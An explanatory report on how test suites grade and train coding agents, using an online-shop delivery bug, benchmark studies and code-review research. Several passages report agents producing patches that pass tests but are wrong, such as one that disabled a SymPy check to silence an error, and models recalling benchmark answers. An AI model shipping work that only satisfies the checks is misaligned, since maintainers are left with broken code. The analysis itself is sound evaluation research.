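# What unit tests miss about good code, and what that means for training coding agents

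## How tests grade and train coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read a project's files, run commands and edit code. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with a score, and usually run tests to decide whether a change is good. Test results are often used in training too, where the agent gets a reward for code that passes and nothing for code that fails. Programmers who review each other's work also consider where a change sits in the project, how much else it touches and how hard the next person will find it to alter. For anyone who has to maintain the code, it matters whether an agent picks up those qualities by learning to pass tests and, if it does not, what could teach them.

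### A small bug and two ways to fix it

Take an online shop that promises free delivery on orders of 50 pounds or more. A customer whose basket comes to exactly 50 pounds pays for delivery anyway. Cut down to its essentials, and written in the language Python, the code looks like this:

```python
# shipping.py: the shared rule
FEES = {"standard": 4, "express": 9}

def shipping_fee(total, method):
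    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return FEES[method]

# checkout.py: the only code that calls the rule
def amount_due(total, method):
    return total + shipping_fee(total, method)
```

The sign `>` means "more than", but the promise was "at least". Somebody reports the problem as an issue, which is a bug report or a request. A programmer then writes a patch, a set of proposed changes to the program's files, and submits it to the project as a pull request, which also includes a description and a discussion. In code review, other programmers read the patch and comment on it. A maintainer, who has the authority to accept or refuse changes, merges it into the project's main code or turns it down.

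A careful pull request also brings a unit test: a small program that runs part of the code on a chosen input and checks the result. (Some programmers keep the name for tests of one isolated component. In the looser sense it covers any test that checks behaviour by running code, and that is the sense that matters for grading agents.) For the shop, one line is enough:

```python
def test_free_at_exactly_50():
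    assert amount_due(50, "standard") == 50
```

On the old code `amount_due` returns 54, and the test fails.

Now suppose that two patches arrive. Patch A goes to the shared rule and changes `>` to `>=`. Patch B leaves the rule alone and works around it at checkout:

```python
# checkout.py after patch B
FEES = {"standard": 4, "express": 9}   # pasted from shipping.py

def amount_due(total, method):
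    if total == 50:
        return total
    if total < 50:
        return total + FEES[method]
    return total + shipping_fee(total, method)
```

Patch B also reformats 40 lines elsewhere in the project that are unrelated to delivery. Customers can't tell the two patches apart, because all other code reaches the rule through checkout, where both patches produce the same totals. With standard delivery, an order of 49 pounds costs 53, an order of 50 costs 50, and an order of 51 costs 51. Both patches pass the new test, and both will pass any other test that goes through checkout.

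### From merged pull request to training task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues set out the standard way to build a test-graded task in *SWE-bench* (2023). They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. A change to the test files suggests that the contributor wrote a test for the fix.

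If the shop had merged patch A together with its test, the conversion would start by separating the fix from the tests and restoring the project to its state before the merge. The tests would then be added and run, and at least one would have to fail, as the exact-50 test does. Once the fix was applied, that test would have to pass. Removing the fix would then leave a task with a known solution and tests to check whether an attempt solves it. Of the 90,000 pull requests, 2,294 passed the filters.

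To grade an agent, the benchmark's software applies the agent's patch to the old code and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests check that the reported problem is fixed. The pass-to-pass tests check that whatever worked before still works. In the shop example, one of these would check that the shop still charges for delivery on a 49-pound order. A SWE-bench task has a median of 51 pass-to-pass tests, and the patch counts as a solution only if every test in both groups passes. The agent works from only the issue and the old code. Brand and Denain (2025) explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the agent can't see the tests or the original human patch.

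That human patch proves that the tests can be passed, but grading never compares the agent's work with it. Jimenez and colleagues count this as a strength, because an agent may find a solution that the original contributor did not think of. It is also a weakness, because the maintainer who accepted the human patch presumably thought about its form, and the grade reflects only as much of that judgement as the tests capture.

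Twelve projects are enough for a benchmark but few for training. In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba automated the recipe and applied it to more than 52,000 repositories. They filtered some 33.3 million pull requests down to about a million. A language model splits each merged change into a fix patch and a test patch. A second program, the building agent, installs what the project needs to run and writes a script that reports pass or fail. This script is the verifier, the general term for anything that scores an agent's work. The building agent can switch the fix on and off to check that its script fails on the buggy code and passes on the repaired code. If the script doesn't, the agent discards it and writes another. This loop raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94% on a held-out set of pull requests.

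A script can satisfy the fail-then-pass rule without running the program, by searching the source files for the text of the fix. For the shop, it could look for `>=` in `shipping.py`. Chen and colleagues had a language model inspect every script and reject those that did this, because a patch can contain the expected text and still be wrong. They were right to reject them, but doing so means the verifier can respond only to how the program behaves. Patch B, which would fail the text search, passes any script that runs checkout.

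The pipeline produced 807,693 tasks. Most start from an issue, but 90,571 use the pull request's title and description instead. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some tests fit their task descriptions badly.

Tasks can also be built without a merged pull request. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from finished code, removes a working piece and asks an agent to rebuild it from a description. The deleted code serves as the reference solution, and a model writes tests by running that code and recording what it does. As before, the tests must fail without the code and pass with it. They are run in six fresh copies of the environment, and must fail in the two where the code is missing and pass in the four where it has been restored.

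### Scores in late 2026

When SWE-bench appeared, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the failures, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500. This subset, SWE-bench Verified, became the usual benchmark for coding agents.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified are now close to the maximum. On Vals AI's leaderboard for the benchmark, as of 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 solved 485 of the 500 tasks (97.00%) at a cost of $1.29 per task, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 482 at $0.10 per task. Vals AI has archived the benchmark as saturated, so it will not add newer models to the leaderboard. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on the quality of generated code, cites the same 97% and concludes that when nearly every model passes, the tests no longer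 show which model's code is better.

The 97% may not generalize to programming as a whole. Brand and Denain found that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks within an hour, and that the human patches for the easiest group changed five lines on average. They attribute this partly to how the benchmark was built, since pull requests that come with their own tests tend to be small, isolated bug fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also reports that every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or task details from memory, and that some tests rejected correct code. OpenAI stopped publishing scores on Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) reports that scores on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%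 in eight months. In July, five months after recommending Pro, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation because it had found so many broken tasks.

Developers have since moved to harder sets. The results table in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), which announces a coding model released in late November, omits SWE-bench Verified. The best score on FrontierCode 2.0, one of the benchmarks it lists, is 47.3%. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) reports 67.3% for the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 100 tasks whose reference solutions change a median of 471 lines. Pigott chose those tasks because they were difficult for current models, which partly explains the lower score. The benchmark also grades differently, giving partial credit against weighted criteria, most of which still run the code, and including conditions meant to capture what a maintainer would refuse to merge.

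### From a grade to a reward

A benchmark uses the test result once, to produce a score. Training uses it over and over. The method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things, receives a number for each try and shifts towards whatever earned the higher numbers. When the number depends only on whether the code passes a set of tests, it is a test-based reward. Ye and colleagues trained Xiaomi's model MiMo-V2.5 in this way on 5,545 tasks, and their set-up is a typical one:

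1. The agent attempts the same task 32 times. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. Hidden tests grade each finished attempt. The reward is 1 if the code passes and 0 if it does not.
3. The training software compares each reward with the rewards of the other attempts at that task.
4. It then adjusts the model so that the steps of the better attempts become more likely and those of the worse attempts less likely.

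The comparison in step 3 yields a number called the advantage. For attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) cover the whole group of attempts at the task. A positive advantage makes the attempt's steps more likely, a negative one makes them less likely, and the size of the number sets the strength of the push. This is the core of GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, note its practical attraction: because the group supplies the standard of comparison, there is less need for a second model to estimate how well an attempt ought to have gone.

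If 8 of the 32 attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If only one attempt passes, its advantage is about +5.57 and each of the 31 failures gets about −0.18, so a rare success changes the model a lot. If all 32 pass or all 32 fail, every advantage is zero because every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the task. Ye and colleagues keep only tasks on which a strong model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. They say they do this because a unanimous result may indicate a defective test, but the filter also makes sense because unanimous results produce no learning.

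The formula uses no information about a patch except its reward. If one attempt produces patch A and another produces patch B, both receive a reward of 1 and the same advantage. That advantage applies to the whole attempt, so the update encourages reformatting 40 unrelated lines as much as correcting the comparison.

The method works for producing agents that solve tasks. Training raised MiMo-V2.5's pass rate from 10.0% to 21.7% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of software repairs that was not part of its training, and from 63.7% to 72.2% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line.

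### Why developers like tests

The first reason to grade with tests is that human review would take too long. One pass through 5,545 tasks at 32 attempts each produces 177,440 patches to grade. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each patch would need almost fifteen working years, while a test suite can run unattended on rented computers.

Tests are also repeatable, so the same patch should get the same grade today and next month. Ye and colleagues require repeated runs in fresh environments to weed out tests that give inconsistent results. Masud and colleagues point out that learned scorers, such as language models that grade code, can drift as models change, whereas compilers and tests do not depend on any model. For fixing issues in real projects, they advise using test results as the main reward wherever a project has tests to run.

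A test result is also hard to argue with. Two reviewers may disagree about whether a special case belongs at checkout, but neither can dispute that the old code charges 54 pounds for a 50-pound order. The test may be a bad one, and an agent may find a way to pass it without doing the work. Even so, *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026), which builds its training tasks with the SWE-Universe pipeline, says that pass or fail on a test suite is widely regarded as the most reliable reward for this kind of task. It rates tests as easy to scale and fairly resistant to gaming, and expert human review as truer to what people want but impossible to scale. Its reservation about tests is that they cover "only a thin layer of intent", which in the shop is the price the customer pays.

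## What a test can and cannot observe

A test suite is a finite list of inputs with an expected result for each. Call the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the expected results $y_1, \dots, y_n$. A program $p$ passes if

$$p(x_i) = y_i \quad \text{for every } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n$$

An input here can be a whole sequence of commands, and a result can include an error or a changed file. The formula uses nothing else about the program, so two programs that give the same results on those $n$ inputs get the same grade.

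A grade based on unit tests leaves out three aspects of code quality. The first is behaviour on inputs that nobody tried, where one more test would expose a fault. The second is speed, memory use and resistance to attack, which can be observed when a program runs, but only if somebody measures them. The third is the text of the code, including names, duplication, the placement of a fix and the size of a change, which no list of inputs and expected results can reveal.

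### Behaviour that nobody tested

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered exhaustively testing a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. There are $2^{54}$ possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. He concluded that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to ...".

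The exception, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, is a function with finitely many possible inputs, which testing can prove correct by trying them all. Suppose the shop took orders only in whole pounds, from 1 to 1,000. With two delivery methods, 2,000 calls would show whether `amount_due` is right. Most programs have far too many inputs for that, so test writers pick a sample.

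Programmers often judge a sample of tests by its coverage, the share of the code's lines or branches that run during the tests. Tests with full coverage can still miss a bug. In the shop's original code, tests at 49 and 51 pounds run every line and take both branches of the delivery rule, and both pass with the bug in place. Mutation testing is a stricter check, in which a tool plants small faults in correct code, such as `>` in place of `>=`, and counts how many make a test fail. The tests at 49 and 51 pounds would not catch that change from `>=` to `>`.

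In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement of how much a small set of tests can miss. HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, had an average of 9.6 tests per problem. They raised that average to 764.1 by having ChatGPT write difficult inputs and then altering those mechanically, for example by adding 1 to a number or dropping an item from a list. When they compared each model's answers with those of the reference solution on these inputs, pass rates fell by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. One problem asked for a function that returns the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's version passed the original tests even though it sorted the elements and then turned the result into a set, which does not keep the order.

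SWE-bench Verified has the same weakness, despite its human screening. It runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined three agents' passing patches and found that 7.8% failed when the projects' other tests were run as well. The paper also introduced PatchDiff, a tool that uses a language model to look for tests on which the agent's patch and the human patch give different results. It found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches.

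A differing patch can still be correct. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong and four correct. They couldn't judge the other 51 because the issues did not specify what should happen. They estimate that about 11% of all the passing patches were wrong. One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library that, in one mode, rejected ordinary points with an error about imaginary coordinates. The agent switched the check off in that mode. This removed the error, but it also let the library create points whose coordinates really were imaginary, which it is supposed to reject.

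Later work searches for gaps in the tests themselves. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, made small changes to the human fixes and found that on 77% of Verified tasks at least one altered version still passed every test. They added 1,014 tests across 211 tasks, and the scores of the ten leading agents fell by 4.2% to 9.0%. In one task from the web framework Django, an agent changed the output of a function called `escape()` but not `urlize()`, which has to read that output. The original tests never called `urlize()`. (Li and colleagues also cite PatchDiff's 29.6% as the share of incorrect patches, which overstates what PatchDiff found.)

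*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest drop. Its new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents (19.78%), and the top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The results also confirm that coverage is a poor guide to test quality. Adding tests for lines that had not run raised the number of tasks on which the tests caught a bad patch only from 190 to 198, whereas tests aimed at planted faults raised it to 251. On a sample from SWE-Bench Pro, scores fell by about as much as on Verified, so the harder tasks did not have better tests.

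These studies used different agents and different methods, so their error rates are not comparable. They also predate the agents that now solve 97% of Verified, whose error rate may be lower. Part of the disagreement is over what the program should do, as the 51 undecided patches show, and no tool for writing tests can settle that.

Writing more tests is still the right remedy for untested behaviour, but agents do not yet do it reliably. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) gave four agents written specifications for 291 tasks and had them build the checks. The agents' checks missed a violation on 18% to 35% of the tasks and rejected a valid implementation on 15% to 27%.

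### Tests that reject good patches

A verifier produces a false positive when it accepts a bad patch and a false negative when it rejects a good one. In coding benchmarks, false negatives usually come from tests that require a detail the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name or the exact words of an error message.

OpenAI found many such tests when it audited SWE-bench Verified. It chose the 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them:

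- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced implementation details that the description left open. One task asks pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to make use of type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a solution that calls its function something else fails before any behaviour has been checked.
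- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't request. A SymPy pull request had fixed three issues with one function. The benchmark's description covers one of them, and its tests cover all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, choosing ones that a strong model kept failing, and nobody audited the other 362. The 59.4% therefore does not describe the benchmark as a whole. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500.

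Over-specific tests also reward memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description does not ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django. OpenAI stopped using Verified in February 2026 mainly because of such memorization.

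SWE-Bench Pro had similar faults. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers judged 249 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, and a separate review by agents and a researcher found 200. Some tests were too strict and others too weak. OpenAI attributes the strict ones to contributors writing tests to check one particular change, not to grade other people's solutions to the same problem.

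How often tests wrongly fail an agent this way depends on which failures one examines. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) used a language model to relax tests that it had flagged as over-specific, and 61% of the patches that had failed only the evaluation tests then passed. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), one agent plants a bug and writes a hidden test for it, and another agent tries to repair the code. Of 50 randomly chosen repairs that had failed only the hidden test, 45 had left the bug in place, three were correct and two were unclear. The two results are compatible because the 61% comes from tasks already suspected of having over-specific tests, while the three in 50 comes from a random sample of failures.

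Benchmark builders now try to screen such tests out. *SWE-sweep* (2026) says that any reasonable fix should pass, and that a test may require the exact wording of a message only if the project has committed itself to that wording. When Ye and colleagues built their training tasks, they had an agent review every assertion (the line of a test that states the expected result) and replace those that depended on wording, incidental order or internal structure. They dropped a task if one of its tests relied on a private name and no behavioural check could replace that test. These changes make the tests fairer, but a test that accepts every correct solution cannot distinguish between different ways of building one.

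### Speed, memory and security

Two programs can return the same answers but take very different amounts of time. Suppose a program looks for duplicate orders by comparing each order with every other. For 1,000 orders, it makes about half a million comparisons, which a computer finishes almost at once. For a million orders, it makes about 500 billion. A test with ten orders will pass whether the method is fast or slow. A test with a million orders and a time limit would expose the slow method, so tests that run the code can check speed. But someone has to think to write that test and choose a time limit, which the issue probably does not state. A time limit can also produce wrong results, because the same code runs faster on some machines than on others.

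Working code is often inefficient or insecure. Kadam cites a benchmark on which GPT-4's programs took an average of 3.12 times as long to run as human-written reference solutions, and another on which real attacks succeeded against about half of each model's functionally correct web back-ends. Those figures come from older models. When Kadam compared thirteen current models, the more capable ones wrote more secure code but not more efficient code. Even so, on SusVibes, a benchmark built from real projects, leading agents wrote working but insecure code for about four in ten tasks.

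Security tests can go wrong in the same way as tests for ordinary behaviour. *AuraForge* (2026) describes a review of 179 wrong verdicts by security tests, and traces three of the recurring faults to tests written against a single implementation.

### Why no test can separate patches A and B

More tests would not expose the difference in structure between the shop's two patches, because both charge the same total at checkout for every possible order. Below 50 pounds, both add the fee for the chosen delivery method, which patch A takes from the shared table and patch B from its pasted copy. From 50 pounds upwards, neither adds a fee. Even the 2,000 calls to `amount_due` that would prove it correct for whole-pound orders would return the same results for both patches.

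Testing the shared rule directly would catch patch B, but only because patch B left the old sign in place. `shipping_fee(50, "standard")` returns 0 after patch A and still returns 4 after patch B, so a test that checks for 0 rejects patch B. If patch B had also changed `>` to `>=` in `shipping.py`, both functions would return the same results as patch A's on every input, while the pasted table and the redundant conditions would remain in `checkout.py`. A test that calls `shipping_fee` also assumes that the rule is in a function with that name, which is the kind of assumption that made the pylint tests unfair.

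The argument holds for any two programs. If $p(x) = q(x)$ for every input $x$, then every test suite gives $p$ and $q$ the same grade, and so does any score calculated from test results, such as the fraction of tests passed. Whatever distinguishes the two programs must lie outside the results. (A program that reads its own source code could escape the argument, but few do.)

Tests are even less able to observe the scope of a patch, meaning how much of the project it touches compared with what the task needs. Scope is a property of the difference between the program before and after the patch, and the grader runs only the finished program. Patch B's 40 reformatted lines have no effect when the code runs. Excess scope does sometimes change behaviour. Of the 77 patches that Wang and colleagues examined, 21 differed from the human patch because they changed something it had left alone, and only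 four because they had omitted a change. Tests can catch extra changes that affect behaviour, but not harmless reformatting that a reviewer has to read through.

Poor structure starts to cost something when the requirement changes. Say the shop raises the threshold for free delivery to 60 pounds. After patch A, the number 50 appears once, in the shared rule, and one edit is enough. After patch B it appears three times, twice in `checkout.py` and once in `shipping.py`. Two edits at checkout would correct the totals but leave a shared rule that still says 50, so a clean change takes three. (Had the shop lowered the threshold to 40, all three would be necessary just to get the totals right.)

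A programmer who doesn't know about the workaround will probably go to the shared rule, change its 50 to 60 and stop there. With standard delivery, customers would then pay:

| Order | Correct total | After patch A | After patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pounds | 54 | 54 | 50 |
| 55 pounds | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| 60 pounds | 60 | 60 | 64 |

The original bug is back at 60 pounds, and customers who spend exactly 50 pounds get free delivery that the shop no longer offers. Patch B causes a similar problem with delivery fees. Whenever there is a delivery charge, checkout now uses its own copy of the fees, so raising a fee in `shipping.py` has no effect.

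A test of the new threshold would expose these mistakes, but it belongs to the later change. When the shop graded patch B, 50 pounds was the correct threshold and patch B met it. Dijkstra likewise considered a program's adaptability as well as its correctness.

### Tests that read the code

Programmers also test the structure of code. They use linters, which scan source code for suspicious or untidy patterns, and architecture tests, which check rules such as "the checkout code must not access the database directly". Many projects run these checks alongside their ordinary tests, and they pass or fail in the same way. Wang and colleagues found such checks in the projects behind SWE-bench, including tests for stray spaces at the ends of lines. They did not count a patch as wrong if it failed only tests of this kind, and they recommend that benchmarks of functional correctness leave such tests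 out.

The shop could write one to keep fee tables out of checkout:

```python
def test_no_fee_table_in_checkout():
    source = open("checkout.py").read()
    assert "FEES" not in source
```

Patch A passes this test and patch B fails it, but the test never calls `amount_due`. It searches the file's text, as a linter would, so it is static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it) written as a unit test. The objection shows only that a verifier can include other kinds of check, and tests that exercise behaviour still have the same limit.

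This check would have passed patch B if its author had named the pasted table `PRICES`. It would also fail a patch that imported the shared table into checkout for a good reason, such as listing the fees for the customer. A general duplicate-code detector would not depend on the name, but it would need a rule for how much repetition is too much. It also could not detect that the delivery rule belongs in `shipping.py`, because that depends on how this project divides up its work, which reviewers know when they read a pull request.

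## Why human reviewers reject patches

Reviewers can object to anything in a patch, whether or not a test could detect it. Several groups of researchers have sorted the objections in old review records, which gives a rough idea of how much of a reviewer's judgement a test suite could replace. These studies predate coding agents and describe how people judge code that other people wrote.

### Three hundred rejected patches

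*Writing Acceptable Patches* (Tao, Han and Kim, 2014) gives the most direct count of why reviewers reject patches. It studied Eclipse, a programming environment, and Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Both used Bugzilla, a bug-tracking system in which reviewers flag patches as accepted or rejected. The study sampled 300 patches at random from 911 flagged as rejected. Two researchers separately read the review comments and noted the reasons for rejection. They agreed on about four in five reasons, settled the rest with the help of a third reader, and identified 12 kinds of objection.

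A rejection in Bugzilla is usually temporary, because the writer can revise the patch and submit it again. Nearly 40% of Firefox patches went through at least one round of rejection and revision. One Eclipse bug, reported in May 2008, took six patches before reviewers accepted a fix in January 2010.

The table gives each reason's share of all the reasons recorded, with an example from the review comments. The last column, which this report adds to Tao and colleagues' findings, shows which faults a test could detect. It uses the three classes of property from the previous section: behaviour; speed, memory and security; and the text of the code.

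| Reason for rejection | Share | Example | Class of property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal solution | 24.6% | A complicated user setting where a link would do | Text, sometimes speed or memory |
| Incomplete fix | 22.3% | A necessary change to one file was missing | Behaviour |
| Unnecessary changes | 11.9% | A check for an empty value that the code did not need | Text |
| Breach of coding style | 9.7% | `if (` left alone on a line | Text |
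| Bad naming | 6.3% | `getActiveEditor` also worked on inactive editors | Text |
| Inconsistent or misleading documentation | 6.1% | A note implied that the code followed a specification, and it did not | Text |
| Missing documentation | 5.7% | No mention that a class uses muted colours by default | Text |
| Test failures | 5.5% | About 20 tests failed | Behaviour |
| New bugs | 4.1% | The patch cured a crash but left a stray quotation mark in a result | Behaviour |
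| Compilation errors | 1.9% | The patch caused errors on the reviewer's machine | Behaviour |
| Duplication | 1.6% | Two methods did almost the same thing under different names | Text |
| Patch too large | 0.3% | A version under 250 lines replaced it | Text |

Tests could in principle catch the four reasons marked "behaviour", which add up to 33.8%. Compilation errors count as behaviour because code that does not compile fails every test. The other 66.2% mostly concerns the text of the code, and the largest categories are suboptimal solutions and unnecessary changes.

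These figures are shares of the reasons for rejection, and one patch can be rejected for several reasons. For example, a patch to Eclipse's help pages drew six objections, including missing explanations, lost formatting and an error that stopped a page from opening. So we can't conclude that two-thirds of the rejected patches would have passed a perfect set of tests.

"Suboptimal solution" is the reason for which it is hardest to tell whether tests could catch the problem. Tao and colleagues use it when a simpler or more efficient fix exists, but do not report how many cases were of each kind. A simpler fix differs in its text, while a more efficient one may differ only in speed, which a timed test could detect. If every suboptimal solution were merely slow, tests could in principle catch 58.4% of the reasons and would still miss the other 41.6%.

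The figure of 33.8% seems high as an estimate of what tests would catch, because it includes incomplete fixes. A test catches an incomplete fix only if somebody thought of the missing case, and the reviewer may have been the first person to do so. Without incomplete fixes, the behavioural reasons come to 11.5%. Compilation errors and test failures, which existing tools report without a reviewer, come to 7.4%. A test suite would have to be much more thorough than most to catch a third of the problems that lead to rejection.

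Simple tools can also handle some of the faults in the text. A linter can find an `if (` alone on a line, and an automatic formatter can prevent it. No tool that simple can detect when a link would have been better than a new setting.

### What decides a rejection

Tao and colleagues also surveyed developers at the two projects, because a common objection isn't necessarily a serious one. They invited 1,785 people and received 246 complete responses, 115 from reviewers and 131 from people who had written patches but never reviewed any. Respondents rated each of the 12 reasons from 1 to 5, first for how decisive it was and then for how hard it was to judge.

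Respondents rated compilation errors, test failures and new bugs as the most decisive reasons to reject a patch. Misleading documentation came fourth, well ahead of missing documentation, perhaps because a wrong description does more damage later than a missing one. Respondents also generally considered suboptimal solutions, duplication and incomplete fixes decisive. They gave less weight to style and naming, and the least to patch size.

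Reviewers want working code before anything else, so a test-based reward is a good starting point. But they will also reject a working patch because its comments are misleading or because they know a better way to do the job.

The most decisive faults also tended to be the hardest to judge. Respondents found it difficult to tell whether a patch introduced new bugs, and fairly difficult to justify calling one suboptimal or incomplete. Missing documentation, bad names and style violations were easy to judge but carried less weight. The main exceptions were compilation errors and test failures, which were both decisive and easy to judge. Automated tools already report those, so reviewers are left with a mix of minor faults and ones that are hard to judge.

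Reviewers were also stricter than writers. They gave significantly higher scores to test failures, new bugs, incomplete fixes, suboptimal solutions and misleading documentation, and writers were not significantly stricter on any of the 12 reasons. Tao and colleagues suggest that writers may concentrate on whether a patch works, while reviewers also care how well it works.

Respondents gave size a low rating, although earlier studies had found that small patches are more likely to be accepted. One respondent explained that a large patch is acceptable if the size is necessary, and a problem if it comes from some other flaw. The survey scores fit this explanation, since respondents rated unnecessary changes as significantly more decisive than size. The findings on size can both be true, because a large patch has more room for unnecessary changes.

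Open-source projects write the same idea into their rules. Rigby, German and colleagues (2014), in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, looked at the review policies of 25 projects and found that they generally require contributions to be small, independent and complete. Their example of an unwelcome contribution fixes a bug and also corrects the indentation of a large section of code. Patch B in the shop does almost the same thing with its 40 reformatted lines. Line count is a poor measure of scope, because a reviewer would object to those lines, which have nothing to do with delivery charges, but would probably accept 40 changed lines that the fix required.

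### Faults that leave behaviour unchanged

Reviewers also find faults in code they go on to accept. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) counts such faults in nine reviews at a company that makes engineering-design software and 23 reviews by university students. It sorts 759 findings into two main kinds. A functional defect could make the program fail when it runs. An evolvability, or maintainability, defect makes the code harder to understand or change, more error-prone or less compliant with standards. The researchers counted a defect as functional when they could not decide which kind it was and could not ask the code's author.

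Even with that rule, about 75% of the findings had no effect on the program's visible behavior. Functional defects made up about 20% of the findings at the company and 13% among the students, and the rest were false alarms. Excluding false alarms, maintainability problems made up 77% of the company's findings and 85% of the students'.

Only about a tenth of the maintainability faults concerned layout, such as indentation and blank lines, which a formatting tool can mostly fix. At the company, about a third concerned names, comments and other documentation, and 55% concerned structure. Structural faults included code that belonged in another module, as in patch B, and code that needed an entirely different approach. The professionals asked for code to be moved more often than the students did. The professionals' programs were far larger, with over a million lines in each product, so there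 were more places where code could be misplaced.

Such faults slow down later work. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite two experiments in which programmers worked on pairs of systems that did the same things but differed in structure. Both systems in each pair would have scored the same on a test suite. In one experiment, new features took 28% longer to add to the system with the worse structure, and errors took 36% longer to fix. In the other, implementing changed requirements took 36% longer and fixing errors took 28% longer.

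Authors sometimes ignore review comments, so a count of comments may overstate what review achieves. Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, counted the changes authors made to their code during review. They considered more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to review code and found only two that consistently did: ConQAT, which monitors software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates molecules. Of the over 1,400 changes they classified by hand, between 69% and 81% improved maintainability, depending on the sample, and the rest affected function. That is close to the 75:25 split of the earlier study, although the projects used different programming languages and review methods.

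The changes most often affected code comments (about 20%), followed by variable and function names (about 10%). Authors and reviewers agreed to drop between 7% and 35% of the review comments. Between 10% and 22% of the changes were not prompted by any recorded review comment. ConQAT's developers said these were almost always improvements that the author had decided on alone.

In ConQAT, bug fixes also needed fewer changes during review than new features. One developer thought this was because fixes usually touch less code. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench consist largely of small bug fixes, so they probably give reviewers less to criticise than everyday programming does.

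*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) compared what people at Microsoft want from code review with what they get. Bacchelli and Bird watched and interviewed 17 developers and testers, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and classified 570 review comments. Of the programmers, 44% named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. Yet only 14% of the comments were about defects, and most of those were about simple slips in logic, such as an overlooked case. Another 29% suggested improvements such as clearer code or the removal of unused parts.

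The second most common category was attempts to understand the change, in which a reviewer asked why the author had done something and the author answered. This suggests that review has benefits that have little to do with the quality of the patch. Developers told Bacchelli and Bird that they learned from each other's code, kept track of what the team was doing and made sure that more than one person understood each part of the program. An automatic verifier could match a reviewer's verdict on every patch without providing any of these benefits.

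All these ratios call for caution, since functional faults may be a small share of the comments partly because reviewers fail to find them. Developers in the Microsoft study said that spotting defects takes a deeper understanding of a change than suggesting improvements does. Several admitted or complained that reviewers look for easy faults, and one senior developer had seen people comment on formatting while missing security problems. Of the programmers surveyed, 91% said unfamiliar files took longer to review.

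### Why earlier testing affects the ratio

Most of the code in these studies had already gone through some testing, so the 75:25 split doesn't show that tests would miss three-quarters of the faults in code generally. The developers at the company that Mäntylä and Lassenius studied tried out their features before asking for a review, and the students had run unit tests. They had presumably fixed whatever those tests exposed before review.

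Suppose a batch of new code contains 100 functional faults and 100 maintainability faults. Testing removes 67 of the functional faults and none of the maintainability faults. If reviewers then find all the remaining faults, they will report 100 maintainability faults and 33 functional ones, a split of about 75 to 25. Most of the faults they report concern maintainability because testing has already removed two-thirds of the functional ones.

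Comparisons between studies support this account. Mäntylä and Lassenius compared their results with those of earlier researchers and found that maintainability faults made up more than half of the faults in seven of eight data sets. The share varied a good deal, and one study with many functional defects had reviewed code after only minimal testing. Other researchers had people review uncompiled code, and the reviewers found many syntax errors. Tao and colleagues make a similar point about their own table, noting that reviewers will rarely reject a patch for a compilation error if the project builds each patch automatically before review.

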